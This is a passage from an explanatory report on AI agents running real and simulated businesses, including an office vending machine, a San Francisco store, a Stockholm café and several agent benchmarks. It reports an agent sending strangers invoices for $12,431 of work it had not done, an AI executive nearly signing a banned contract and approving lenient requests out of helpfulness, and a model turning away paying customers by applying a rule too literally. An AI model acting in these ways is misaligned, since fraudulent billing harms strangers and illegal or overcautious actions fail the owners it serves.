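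Adding a second AI as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the AI chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also nearly signed a type of onion contract that American law has banned since 1958. Anthropic attributes many of the errors to the models being trained to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as a friend would. People still stacked the shelves and sorted out the worst mistakes.

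*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that people could run the machine much better than AI. Petersson thought AI was about two years from running a company like Walmart, but accepted that it does worse in more complicated businesses. The company's own shops show these difficulties. Its San Francisco store opened with $100,000 and was down to $60,000 by September, according to an SFGate reporter who visited it and is quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One shop assistant felt almost as if he ran the store himself while the AI kept a checklist. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI manager also dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of its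 own attendance policy.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm under an AI manager called Mona. Futurism reports that Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating, but ordered bread too late on some days and too much on others. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that in its first week Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the staff warned the eggs would probably explode. The missing stove was not tacit knowledge, since any barista could have told Mona about it, but Mona had not asked. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

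Models do much better in simulated businesses than in real ones. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running vending machines, GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. They had trouble finding customers and earned nothing in 72 hours, and one sent strangers invoices worth $12,431 for work it had not done.

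In the most recent test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three current models ran five businesses each, and all fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business started with $1,000 on 30 November 2026 and that the rules banned unsolicited messages to customers.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
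| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses exclude the cost of running the models. But few new businesses would make a profit in their first 77 hours under any manager, and the test had no human competitors. A better comparison is the share of people who bought something after clicking on an advertisement. It was 1.7% for Claude, while Faisal puts the usual rate for businesses run by people at about 4%.

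GPT-6.2 Astra came first because the ranking counted only profit. It lost less than Claude, which was making sales, because it spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers after applying a rule about delivery times too literally. The lowest loss was a reasonable measure of success over three days, but an owner who wanted a business that could grow would have preferred Claude's results.
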